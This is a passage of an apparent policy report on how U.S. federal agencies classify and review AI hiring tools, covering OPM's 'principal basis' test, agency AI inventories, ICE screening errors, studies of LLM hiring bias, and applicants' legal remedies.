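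*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, also showed no significant gender gap. A field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points in favor of White names, so on this measure most of the newer models did better than human employers.

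Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias by name on average, but individual scores could still differ widely by name. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one weakened résumé for a surgeon 30 points under one surname and 70 under another. The researchers picked out such cases afterward, and others went in the opposite direction, so they don't establish a pattern. Such differences would still matter to an applicant near a passing score of 70.

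An agency that tested only names would also miss any effect of traits stated directly in an application, such as a disability, which federal eligibility documents can reveal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) covered 177 occupations and used résumés that stated these traits outright. It found that alignment, the training meant to make models behave as intended, increased the traits' influence on hiring decisions.

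Applicants' own use of AI can also bias AI screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) ran simulations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each chose four of ten candidates, and each model favored résumés it had written. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that a candidate's score can change with the model that wrote the application, even when the qualifications are the same. The candidates in that study had not applied for the jobs, and nobody had compared the scores with a recruiter's. Still, an official would have trouble spotting this bias in a single file, because better phrasing looks like better evidence of a candidate's qualifications.

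### Which findings apply to federal staff

The University of Washington result probably overstates the risk for a minimum-qualifications check, where an HR specialist applies a written standard, often has a right answer, and must defend the decision. The result applies better to a manager using AI match rationales to choose among 30 qualified finalists. Much like the study's volunteers, that manager has several acceptable candidates, wide discretion and no single correct choice. Scoring the quality of experience falls somewhere between, since a crediting plan limits discretion without removing it.

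Training and experience are weaker reasons to expect independent review. The European professionals had both, as well as a financial incentive, but the biased model still influenced them. Hiring experience also made no detectable difference among the American volunteers, though probably few of them were hiring specialists.

Accountability is the best reason to expect federal officials to review AI output more independently than the volunteers did. Officials sign their decisions, OPM can audit them, and a veteran who loses a preference can complain. The volunteers faced nothing similar. But accountability can also make officials more likely to defer to the AI, because they may find a mistake harder to explain if they departed from its output than if they agreed with it.

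The study's time pressure applies most directly to federal hiring. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé because they wanted to match real screening, where people have little time and rely on shortcuts.

### What full review costs in staff time

In this illustration, which uses assumed times, an HR specialist reviews 400 applicants for the contract specialist job, taking five minutes to read each application and three to write a decision that cites it. Reading an AI summary instead takes one minute, and having an AI draft of the reasons cuts the writing to one minute.

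| Way of working | Minutes per application | Hours for 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI: read the file and write the reasons | 5 + 3 = 8 | 53.3 |
| AI summary, then a full reading and edited reasons | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 46.7 |
| AI summary and edited reasons only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 13.3 |

A specialist who reads the files, as the memo requires, saves less than seven hours, compared with 40 for one who skips them. The smaller figure assumes the specialist can edit the AI's reasons for each rejection in a minute. If the specialist writes the reasons for 150 rejections from scratch, to avoid merely restating the AI's, the total time rises to 51.7 hours and the saving falls to 1.7 hours.

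Under full review, AI saves time only if it cuts reading and writing by more than the minute it takes to read the summary. It might do so by, for example, marking the relevant lines so that a file takes four minutes instead of five. That would save another 6.7 hours if the specialist still read the unmarked lines.

The incentive to skip full review grows with the workload. OPM's roadmap allows 15 calendar days for this stage, which contain at most 11 working days, or 88 hours. A specialist with two such vacancies would need more time than that either way: 107 hours without AI, or 93 with AI and full review. Reading only the summaries would take 27 hours, so the specialist would finish in the first week.

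For one vacancy, AI with full review saves a specialist 6.7 hours, which is less than one working day out of the 87-day average that Starr wanted to shorten. AI may save more time on tasks that don't require an official to reread hundreds of files, such as drafting announcements or finding missing forms. It could also improve decisions without making them faster, which would be a good use of AI but isn't what the memo's opening promises. If the specialist decides first and the AI then flags 40 of the 400 decisions as possible mistakes, rechecking those at three minutes each adds two hours and might save several applicants from being wrongly rejected.

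### What a clean sample can establish

Kupor let agencies choose the sample size for their accuracy checks, and the size matters. Suppose an agency's tool has proposed 3,000 rejections across many vacancies, and staff check a random 60 and find no mistakes.

If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that 60 random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^60. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so at 95% confidence the agency can rule out only error rates above roughly 5%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, or 5% for 60 cases. Five percent of 3,000 is 150, so the tool may have wrongly proposed rejecting up to about 150 people even though the sample contained no errors.

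The true error rate could also be zero, because the sample only puts an upper limit on the rate the agency could have missed. A single error among the 60 cases would raise that limit to nearly 8%. To lower it to 1%, the agency would need about 300 cases with no errors, which would take 40 hours at eight minutes each. It could spread that work over many vacancies, and an agency that uses the tool widely should have the staff time to do it.

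The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every mistake. If they see the AI's reasons first and miss half of the wrongful rejections, finding no errors in a sample of 60 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. The checkers should therefore judge the applications without seeing the AI's answer.

The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. If only ten of the 60 applicants had claimed veterans' preference, the tool could be wrong about a quarter of all such applicants and there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors among those ten. An agency that wants to know how its tool treats veterans or applicants with disabilities has to deliberately include enough of them in its sample.

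## How agencies have applied the test

Agencies had been applying the principal-basis test for more than a year before OPM published its interpretation in August 2026, mostly to AI unrelated to hiring. Their 2025 AI use case inventories list the uses they considered high-impact and the ones they exempted, often with a sentence or two of explanation. Because each agency describes its own systems, the inventories are better evidence of how agencies justify their classifications than of how their staff use AI output.

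### How many uses kept the label

OMB's combined list for 2025 has 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The list leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact. They put another 110 in a new category for uses that M-25-21 presumes are high-impact but the agency has determined are not.

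The high-impact label was therefore at least a possibility for 555 uses, and agencies exempted about 20% of them. The share of presumed high-impact uses that avoided the label is probably higher, because some of the 445 may fall outside OMB's 15 presumed categories, and an agency that overlooked the presumption would have listed its tool as "not high-impact".

In 2024, agencies flagged 351 AI uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, the labels that came before "high-impact". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts that at 16.5% of the total, compared with 12.3% in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of flagged uses rose by 27%, while the total rose by 69%.

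Government Executive reported faster growth, of 105%, because it started from 1,757 uses in 2024. That baseline probably comes from OMB's first release of the 2024 list. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* (2024) gave similar figures at the time, including only 227 flagged uses. Measured from 227, the number of flagged uses would seem to have almost doubled.

NASA's reporting accounts for part of the drop from 16.5% to 12.3%. The agency listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18 the year before, mainly because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It labeled one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

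Brookings also matched more than 1,000 individual uses from one year to the next by agency and name, including 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024. Agencies kept the label on 175 of those, or 85%, and removed it from 32. They added it to eight other uses. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, such as machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies explained the removal by saying that the output was not a principal basis for a decision.

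The 85% figure suggests that most agencies carried their old labels over. But 144 of the 351 flagged uses had no match, and these would include any tool that an agency renamed when it changed the label. The downgrades are also hard to attribute to a new definition, since the 2024 definition already included "principal basis". Some tools may have changed, and agencies may have found the exemption easier to claim once the Chief AI Officer no longer had to make the determination personally.

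### Differences between agencies

Some departments apply the label far more often than others. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's file.

| Department | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | Under 1% |

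DHS and HHS also used the exemption heavily. In January 2026, DHS had 51 active uses labeled high-impact and 46 that it had exempted, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). HHS exempted 13 and kept the label on two. If the DHS figure did not change before OMB combined the lists, these two departments made more than half of the government's 110 exemptions.

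Different missions explain some of this. VA treats patients, while HHS mostly funds, regulates and studies health care. Health and medical uses make up 45% of VA's list and 20% of HHS's. Still, HHS lists 89 such uses, and neither of its two high-impact tools is clinical. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to care for unaccompanied children, and the other is a test of identity checks in a system for eligibility workers. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studied the inventories, was surprised that HHS had so few high-impact tools, because OMB's interest in human health and safety is practically "a category in high-impact built for them".

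### A tool for tracking separated families

The HHS Office of Refugee Resettlement cares for children who arrive in the country without a parent or are separated from one by officials. When border officers separate a child from a parent or guardian, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must send the office information about that adult and the reason for the separation. The information arrives as free text and is sometimes incomplete. Staff used to track it by hand and did so inconsistently.

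FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes the system that HHS now uses with Palantir, a data analysis company, for this work. The AI extracts details from each notice, makes them searchable and checks for missing information that staff can then request from CBP. HHS labeled the system safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, it determined that the system was presumed high-impact but did not meet the definition. HHS reasoned that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its output is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.

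HHS may well be right. If the AI wrongly reports that a phone number is missing, someone asks CBP for a number the office already has. It is more serious if the AI reports that a notice is complete when it doesn't give the reason for the separation, because staff may never ask for it. Whether the output is then a principal basis for leaving the case alone depends on whether anyone reads the notice. HHS's published reason doesn't address this, because it describes the AI's task and the test concerns how people use the result. Even if HHS's conclusion is correct, its explanation would fall short of Kupor's model wording for hiring tools, which calls for "the specific facts of the workflow".

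The same office has a second tool, for forms that raise concerns about children it has released. In the 2024 inventory, HHS wrote that the AI would also recommend which forms to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 has a new title and mentions only extracting data and checking completeness. HHS had a good reason to drop the label if the tool no longer ranks forms, but not if HHS only removed the ranking from the description. A comparison by name, like the one Brookings made, would miss this case because the title changed.

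A third HHS tool more closely resembles a hiring tool. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which awards scholarships to future doctors and nurses, plans to have generative AI read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". HHS had flagged this use in 2024. In 2025, it did not list the use as presumed high-impact, so it gave no reason why the use did not meet the definition of high-impact. The tool was not yet in use. For a comparable hiring tool, Kupor would want each score to be traceable to an adopted scoring plan and to the applicant's own words.

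### What critics and agencies make of the test

Wirtschafter told FedScoop that "principal basis" is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She said high-impact AI usually informs a person, who then acts, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI was a principal basis. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

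That question is easier to answer, but it would cover a lot of harmless software, including the search function an HR specialist uses to find a résumé. An agency would then need another way to separate minor uses from serious ones.

Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told FedScoop that agencies don't publish full analyses of the exceptions they claim, so outsiders can't check them. His complaint would apply under any definition. Quinn Anex-Ries, the analyst who later criticized the OPM memo, noted that the HHS justifications were two sentences long and questioned whether HHS had made "a faithful reading of the definition or an opportunistic reading". HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

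DHS mostly argued that its AI plays a supporting role. One exempted tool, ELITE, helps immigration officers find people by extracting information from documents such as warrants. DHS wrote that the output is "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format, and is not a principal basis for action against anyone. But officers may go to the address, and if they do so without checking it against the warrant, their action depends on an address that the AI supplied and nobody verified.

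The argument resembles one that DHS made under the earlier policy. Just Security reported that the department had classed some uses as not rights-impacting because a person reviewed the output. Under Vought's memo, human review alone is not a sufficient reason. Saying that AI plays a "supporting role" is a better argument only if the agency can identify what else supports the decision.

NASA gave more detail about its process, but not about its reasons. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that every NASA use had gone through an impact assessment, and that the agency had identified three as potentially high-impact but concluded that they did not meet the criteria. She said few NASA systems are in operation because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict.

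### Labels that changed around the deadline

Several agencies relabeled AI uses around April 3, 2026, the deadline for complying with the seven practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency had moved an AI records management system out of the high-impact category. The Department of Energy did the same for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which were the department's only deployed high-impact uses.

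These changes are easy to defend, although their timing looks suspicious. A general office assistant is not tied to any one decision, and the agencies may have labeled it too cautiously the first time. A deadline also gives officials a reason to recheck their lists. The relabeling would be more worrying if it had involved tools that score or identify people.

Other agencies changed a tool's status instead of its label. VA moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired them, and filled in the required answers for the 90 that remained in use. The State Department retired one high-impact use. Waivers were rare. Energy reported one, in which the Chief AI Officer had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The tool was labeled "not high-impact", so it needed no waiver, and someone had apparently confused the two procedures.

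Many agencies that kept the label did not show that they had followed the practices. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. That count may overstate the problem, because many of the 445 were not yet in use and OMB requires the answers only for deployed ones. Agencies marked appeals as in progress for 78 uses and not applicable for 34, and left the rest blank, which doesn't prove that they skipped the work.

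DHS published its update in July, more than three months late. It filled in most of the missing answers for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found some odd revisions. CBP removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a justification and deleted its published answers about safeguards. DHS also downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but explained that the system works as an advanced search function.

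Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that once DHS lowers its view of a system's risk, "the file gets thinner". OMB's reporting rules encourage this because agencies don't have to answer the questions about testing and monitoring for an exempted use. A reader who doubts an exemption would want to see those answers, and CBP could easily have left its old ones in place.

### Résumé screening at ICE

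The clearest hiring example in the 2025 inventories is the "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, to review résumés and score candidates. ICE began using it in January 2026 and labeled it high-impact, according to FedScoop. The pre-deployment testing, impact assessment and independent review were still in progress. ICE had retired the tool by July.

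ICE had applied the default that Starr would soon call overly cautious. Under OPM's later reasoning, ICE might have avoided the label, but only if an official could trace each score to an adopted plan and confirm the score. Even with the label, ICE started before the tests were finished. DHS did not tell FedScoop why the tool was retired, so it is unclear whether it failed a test, missed the deadline or was no longer useful.

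Other hiring tools may be harder to find, because OMB requires individual entries for certain commercial products only if the use is high-impact. An HR office might summarize résumés with the same commercial chatbot that the rest of the agency uses for email. If the agency decides that this use is not high-impact, the public may see only that the agency has a chatbot.

### Recruits sent to the wrong training

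In January 2026, NBC News reported a more serious error at ICE. Two unnamed officials said an AI tool had misclassified new recruits in mid-fall 2025, during a hiring surge. The Independent relayed their account in *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. DHS had not answered The Independent's request for comment when the article appeared, so the details come only from those two officials.

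ICE recruits who were already law enforcement officers took four weeks of online classes, while everyone else was supposed to spend eight weeks at the agency's academy in Georgia. The AI was meant to find the experienced officers by scanning résumés. According to the officials, it picked anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including people who had held some other kind of officer job and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

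The tool put most of the new applicants in the experienced group, and ICE sent some of them to field offices without the academy course. The officials did not know how many, or how many of those had begun making arrests. They said field offices provide further training, which the recruits had probably received. After discovering the mistake, ICE began reviewing the résumés by hand and calling people back to the academy.

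A check against the source would have easily caught this error. Kupor wants AI output to identify the evidence for each finding. Here the AI concluded that the recruit had police experience, so the evidence would have been a line such as "compliance officer at a bank", which any reader could see was not police work. A cited line makes favorable findings like this one quick to verify.

The errors were common enough that even a small random sample would have revealed them, though small samples can miss rarer ones. If half of the people in the experienced group did not belong in it, the chance of drawing ten at random and finding no mistakes would be about one in a thousand. Before ICE assigned the first class, someone could have done this check in about an hour.

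On OPM's reading, the tool's output was a principal basis for the training assignments, because ICE acted on the sorting before reading the résumés. The memo has no row for assigning recruits to training, but M-25-21's employment category is broad enough to include it, and sending untrained officers to make arrests also affects public safety. The tool may not have been AI as M-25-21 defines it, however. Officials called it AI, but the error they described is one that a keyword search would make, and a filter in which a programmer had typed the word "officer" would not count.

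It is unclear whether this was the GPT-4 tool in the inventory. The error happened months before that tool's listed start date of January 2026, which suggests it was a different tool, but start dates in the DHS inventory are not always complete. The inventory listed ICE's translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed until the July update gave a start date of June 2025.

### Drafting tools at OPM and the General Services Administration

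USA Class, OPM's AI tool for helping agencies draft position descriptions, fits the test more easily because officials can correct its drafts before anyone relies on them. According to CDO Magazine, OPM planned to start opening the tool to USA Staffing users across the government in early May 2026. Kupor said at the time that defining a job "too often" takes longer than it should.

Because agencies share USA Class, an error in it could spread more widely than one in a single office's chatbot. If the tool tends to overstate the experience a contract specialist needs, the same mistake could enter position descriptions at dozens of agencies, and each reviewer would see only one of those descriptions. OPM can notice the pattern more easily than any agency by comparing the tool's drafts with the descriptions officials finally adopt.

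The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, uses AI to help classify jobs. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* noted in March that GSA was one of the agencies that hoped AI would make a smaller staff more productive. GSA's public inventory doesn't sort uses by risk level, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the agency considers its classification tool high-impact or has made a determination about it. The use is probably safe on OPM's reading, since the memo treats job classification as drafting.

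### AI interviews for Tech Force

The interviews planned for the Tech Force program would bring AI closer to selection. In the program's first round, applicants had to pass a technical assessment, a résumé review and a screening interview. OPM put those who passed on shared certificates, referral lists that any participating agency can hire from. Just under 10,000 people had applied by March, and the government aimed to hire about 1,000.

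CodeSignal's AI agents would give hiring managers recordings and summaries, but CBS News did not say whether the AI interviews would replace the screening interview or come later. An applicant who fails the screening interview does not reach the shared certificate and loses a chance at every participating agency. A manager who sees only the applicants on the certificate can't correct a mistaken rejection. If the AI interviews decide who gets on the certificate, the independent review has to happen at OPM before the certificate goes out.

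Listening to a thousand 20-minute interviews would take an official 333 hours. CodeSignal also supplies transcripts. Two people say roughly 3,000 words in 20 minutes, which an official could read in about 12 minutes, reducing the total to 200 hours. But software presumably produces the transcripts too, and it may mistranscribe technical terms or unfamiliar accents. Before rejecting an applicant, the official should at least listen to the answers that decided it. A strict reading of Kupor's condition that officials review "the entirety of the package" would require listening to the whole recording.

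If managers read only the summaries, this use of AI would count as high-impact. OPM would then have to follow the seven practices, obtain a waiver or rely on the exemption for pilots. CBS News called the program a pilot, but the exemption covers only pilots of limited scale and duration.

Tech Force probably meets the limit on scale, because its 1,000 planned hires are under 1% of the roughly 123,000 people agencies hired between January 2025 and March 2026. It is less clear whether it meets the limit on duration. CBS News mentioned no end date, and officials told the network that AI interviews would probably become more common in the coming years. ICE has already used the term "pilot" loosely. In July, it moved a license plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted the entries about the tool's safeguards.

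Even in a real pilot, OPM would have to let applicants opt out when possible. OPM would struggle to argue that a human interview is impossible, since it had already screened one group of Tech Force applicants without this system. Applicants with a speech disability, for example, might have good reason to choose a human interview. A pilot could also settle the question on which the exemption depends. The software could record whether managers open the recordings before rejecting someone, and OPM could compare their decisions with those of managers who heard the interviews and saw no summary.

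### Since the memo

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced that it exempted a hiring tool based on the memo. OPM does not appear to have published results from the Tech Force interviews either. This is only weak evidence that little has happened, because an agency can make a determination by writing to its own Chief AI Officer, and the public may not hear of it until the next inventory.

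Starr promised better search and plain-language job titles and descriptions for USAJOBS, USA Staffing and USA Hire, OPM's assessment platform. Since August, however, OPM does not appear to have announced an AI feature in USA Staffing that evaluates applicants. Better search and clearer job titles would help people find jobs without evaluating them. A built-in résumé summary or score would be different, because HR offices across the government could start using it at once, and each agency would still need its own determination.

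Kupor also offered agencies help through a new AI Governance and Adoption Program. He gave no schedule for OPM's promised oversight of AI-assisted examining and did not say what the reviewers would look for. OPM has apparently published no findings. Its reviewers could ask for evidence missing from the inventories, such as how often specialists opened the applications they rejected. Because the reviewers would sometimes be checking the use of software that OPM built, under an exemption that OPM recommended, it would help if they published their findings.

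## What protects applicants when a use is not high-impact

An agency that documents why a hiring tool is not high-impact can skip the seven minimum practices, but that determination "changes nothing else", as Kupor put it, and the rest of the law on federal hiring still applies. Most of that law protects particular groups, such as veterans, or forbids particular reasons for a decision, such as age, so it offers much less protection to someone whose résumé a tool simply misread.

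### The five checks

Kupor listed five things that agencies must verify before they deploy AI in hiring, and periodically afterward.

The first is that AI-assisted rating, ranking and referral apply veterans' preference correctly. Eligible veterans generally get 5 or 10 extra points, so an agency could test the tool on past cases to see whether each veteran gets the right number. The second is that AI-enabled steps are accessible to people with disabilities and allow for reasonable accommodation, such as a different interview format for an applicant with a speech disability.

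The third check, on privacy, is that agencies may process applicants' data only in tools they have authorized, so an HR specialist may not paste résumés into a personal chatbot account. The fourth is that each hiring action must remain documented and auditable. Kupor did not say how long agencies should keep an AI summary, or whether they must keep the version the official saw.

The last check is that applicants can still seek reconsideration of "adverse eligibility determinations". A footnote limits this to avenues that already exist, such as an agency's own correction procedures, and requires only that AI not obstruct them. An automated help desk that answered every query by repeating the rejection would presumably fail this check. The wording fits applicants found ineligible better than those who qualified but scored slightly too low.

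None of the five checks covers whether the tool treats people differently by race, sex or age. Such discrimination is illegal however the tool is labeled, but an agency could complete all five without looking for it.

### Job-related criteria

The broadest protection is 5 CFR 300.103, which requires hiring criteria to be job-related and covers all applicants for competitive service jobs. Kupor (2026), in *Ending Use of Administrative Careers with America Assessments*, reminded agencies that competitive hiring above grade GS-4, near the bottom of the main federal pay scale, must include a validated assessment, and gave structured résumé reviews as one example. An agency that uses AI to conduct such a review therefore needs evidence that the review measures something the job requires, even if the use is not high-impact.

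Applicants can enforce the regulation only in part. Under 5 CFR 300.104, an applicant can appeal an employment practice to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears personnel cases, if OPM administers or requires the practice. The Board may not have jurisdiction over a tool that an agency bought and set up for itself. The applicant has a better argument for jurisdiction if the tool is part of USA Staffing or applies one of OPM's qualification standards.

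The appeal must also concern a practice, and the Board does not count a single irregular decision as one. AI may help applicants meet this requirement, because software that misreads every résumé of a certain kind looks much more like a practice than an HR specialist's mistake on one résumé. But an applicant sees only their own rejection and would have trouble showing the pattern.

OPM has been taking over some of the Board's work. Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*, reported that four regulations would move several types of adverse action appeals from the Board to OPM. Adverse actions are firings and similar measures against existing employees. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that OPM had also proposed to take over appeals from applicants rejected for their conduct or character. If OPM ever took over appeals about employment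 practices too, it would rule on complaints about its own software.

### Veterans

Veterans have the strongest individual remedy. Under 5 U.S.C. 3330a, a veteran entitled to preference who believes an agency has violated a law or regulation on veterans' preference can complain to the Department of Labor within 60 days of the alleged violation. If the department does not resolve the complaint within 60 days, the veteran can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and can move the case to a federal court if the Board takes too long. A successful veteran can recover lost wages, and twice as much if the violation was willful.

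This remedy covers uncredited experience as well as missing points. When experience counts toward qualifying for a competitive service job, the law entitles these veterans to credit for all experience material to the job, including unpaid work. If an AI summary leaves out a veteran's volunteer work negotiating leases for a charity and the HR specialist relies on that summary, the agency could break the law.

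The Board will not redo the assessment, however. In *Miller v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that the Board can ask whether an agency considered a veteran's experience, but not whether it gave that experience the right weight. If a specialist read about the leases and thought them too minor, the decision would probably stand. OPM's exemption depends on a similar question, whether the official looked at the record, but in a veteran's case someone outside the agency can investigate.

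### Applicants with disabilities

Section 501 of the Rehabilitation Act applies the employment standards of the Americans with Disabilities Act to federal agencies. An agency must provide reasonable accommodation during hiring unless that would cause undue hardship. It also may not use selection criteria that screen out a person because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

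An applicant can use the second rule without statistics about a whole group. Suppose a tool lowers applicants' scores for gaps in employment, and one applicant has a 14-month gap because of cancer treatment. If that person did not get the job because of the gap, the agency would have to show why continuous employment matters for the work, even if nobody intended any harm.

Applicants usually have to ask for an accommodation, which is easy when an AI interviews them on screen, but they won't know to ask if an AI screens their résumé without their knowledge. Agencies are in a much better position than applicants to notice when a screener creates a need for accommodation, and Kupor's second check gives them a reason to test for it.

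### Finding out that AI was involved

No general rule requires an agency to tell a rejected applicant that AI helped evaluate the application. The high-impact label would not have changed this, because the seven practices do not include notice.

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets US citizens and permanent residents ask an agency for records about themselves that it keeps in a system searchable by name or another personal identifier. An applicant might get a copy of an AI summary this way, but only if the HR office saved it in such a system. The agency can withhold examination material if releasing it would compromise the fairness of the process, so the scoring guide will often stay secret.

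The Act also requires agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate and complete enough to ensure fairness. A summary that wrongly listed an applicant as having no contracting experience would seem to violate this requirement. But courts have often refused to let people use the Privacy Act to reargue personnel decisions, and damages require an intentional or willful violation. Because of these limits, the Act is more useful to applicants for obtaining evidence than for reversing a rejection.

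An applicant might also look for a privacy impact assessment. Agencies prepare these for many systems that hold personal data, and often publish them. An assessment can show that an office uses a screening tool, but not what the tool did with a particular application.

### Age bias and *Babb v. Wilkie*

Federal agencies can break the law on age discrimination even when age did not change the result. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act requires federal personnel actions affecting people aged 40 or over to be "free from any discrimination based on age". In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), Noris Babb, a pharmacist at the Department of Veterans Affairs, argued that her age had affected decisions about promotion and training. The government replied that she had to prove the decisions would have been different if not for her age. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 8 to 1.

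Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Court illustrated the rule with a hypothetical promotion. A 35-year-old employee earns 90 points on fair criteria, and a 55-year-old earns 85. The employer then deducts five points from anyone over 40, so the older employee has 80 and loses the promotion. The older employee would have lost even without the deduction, but the decision is still not free from discrimination, because the employer considered age in making it.

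The remedy depends on how age affected the decision. An applicant who shows only that age played a part can get forward-looking relief, such as an order to stop the deduction. Getting the job, back pay or damages for losing the job requires proof that the applicant would have been hired if age had not been considered.

Suppose an AI tool deducts three points from résumés with graduation dates before 1995, and the passing score is 70. An applicant who deserves 68 gets 65 and would have failed anyway, so a court could order the agency to fix the tool but would not award back pay. An applicant who deserves 72 gets 69 and fails because of the deduction. To get back pay, that applicant still has to show that a manager would have picked them from the referral list, since passing only makes a candidate available for selection.

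This threshold is far below "principal basis". If an HR specialist reads the whole application, finds a score of 69 reasonable under the crediting plan, and writes a careful justification from the record, OPM would generally not consider the AI's score a principal basis for the rejection. Under *Babb*, the three points could still make the decision unlawful, because independent review does not remove a bias that the specialist has adopted without noticing. Conversely, if an official approves an AI's rejections without reviewing them, the output is a principal basis even if the tool is neutral about age.

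The opinion does not discuss software, so applying it to AI screening is an inference from its reasoning. An agency might argue that a language model does not discriminate "based on age", as the law means it, when an old graduation date affects its output. The argument would be stronger if the tool only favored recent software skills, which younger applicants may have more often. Discrimination would be hard to prove in either case, because a model has no written "minus three" rule. Someone would have to submit matched résumés with different dates and compare the scores. An agency could do that during the pre-deployment testing it must do for high-impact AI, but a rejected applicant rarely has access to the tool.

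In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, read the similar wording in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 the same way. Title VII bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, so in that circuit at least, the argument extends beyond age.

### Disparate impact after 2025

*Babb* concerns treating people differently. Under a separate theory, disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it excludes one group much more than another and the employer cannot justify it. This theory is well suited to challenging AI screening because an applicant does not have to prove what the software was responding to.

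The main federal standard has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. According to eCFR, they were meant to "apply the same principles to the Federal Government" as to other employers. OPM's *Legal Aspects of Assessment* lists reviews of experience from résumés among the procedures the guidelines cover. The guidelines' best-known test compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 120 of 200 men (60%) and 84 of 200 women (42%), the women's rate is 70% of the men's. A ratio under 80% generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer then needs to show that the procedure is valid.

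The government has since turned against this approach. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The department linked this opinion to the order, according to Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026). The department argued that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of intent. According to National Law Review's summary of the department's view, plaintiffs must prove that a practice is unreasonable and that it caused the disparity.

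OPM then removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations through an interim rule that took effect on July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws on job discrimination, has not yet withdrawn the guidelines. By October it had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

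Disparate impact law still gives applicants some protection. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that the DOJ opinion neither changes Title VII nor ends private lawsuits. Judges do not have to follow the opinion, but agencies normally do, so an applicant who relies on selection rates will probably lose inside the executive branch and have to persuade a court.

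Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defends disparate-impact theory in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) because it tests whether a screening device "actually measure[s] what the job requires." That test still applies in federal hiring after the July rule, because OPM kept the job-relatedness requirements. But a gap in selection rates no longer triggers scrutiny under OPM's regulations. Kupor's list of good uses for AI, issued four weeks later, includes identifying "adverse impact" in aggregate hiring data, so agencies can still look for such gaps, but the OPM memo does not require them to look or to act on what they find.

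### A new process for discrimination complaints

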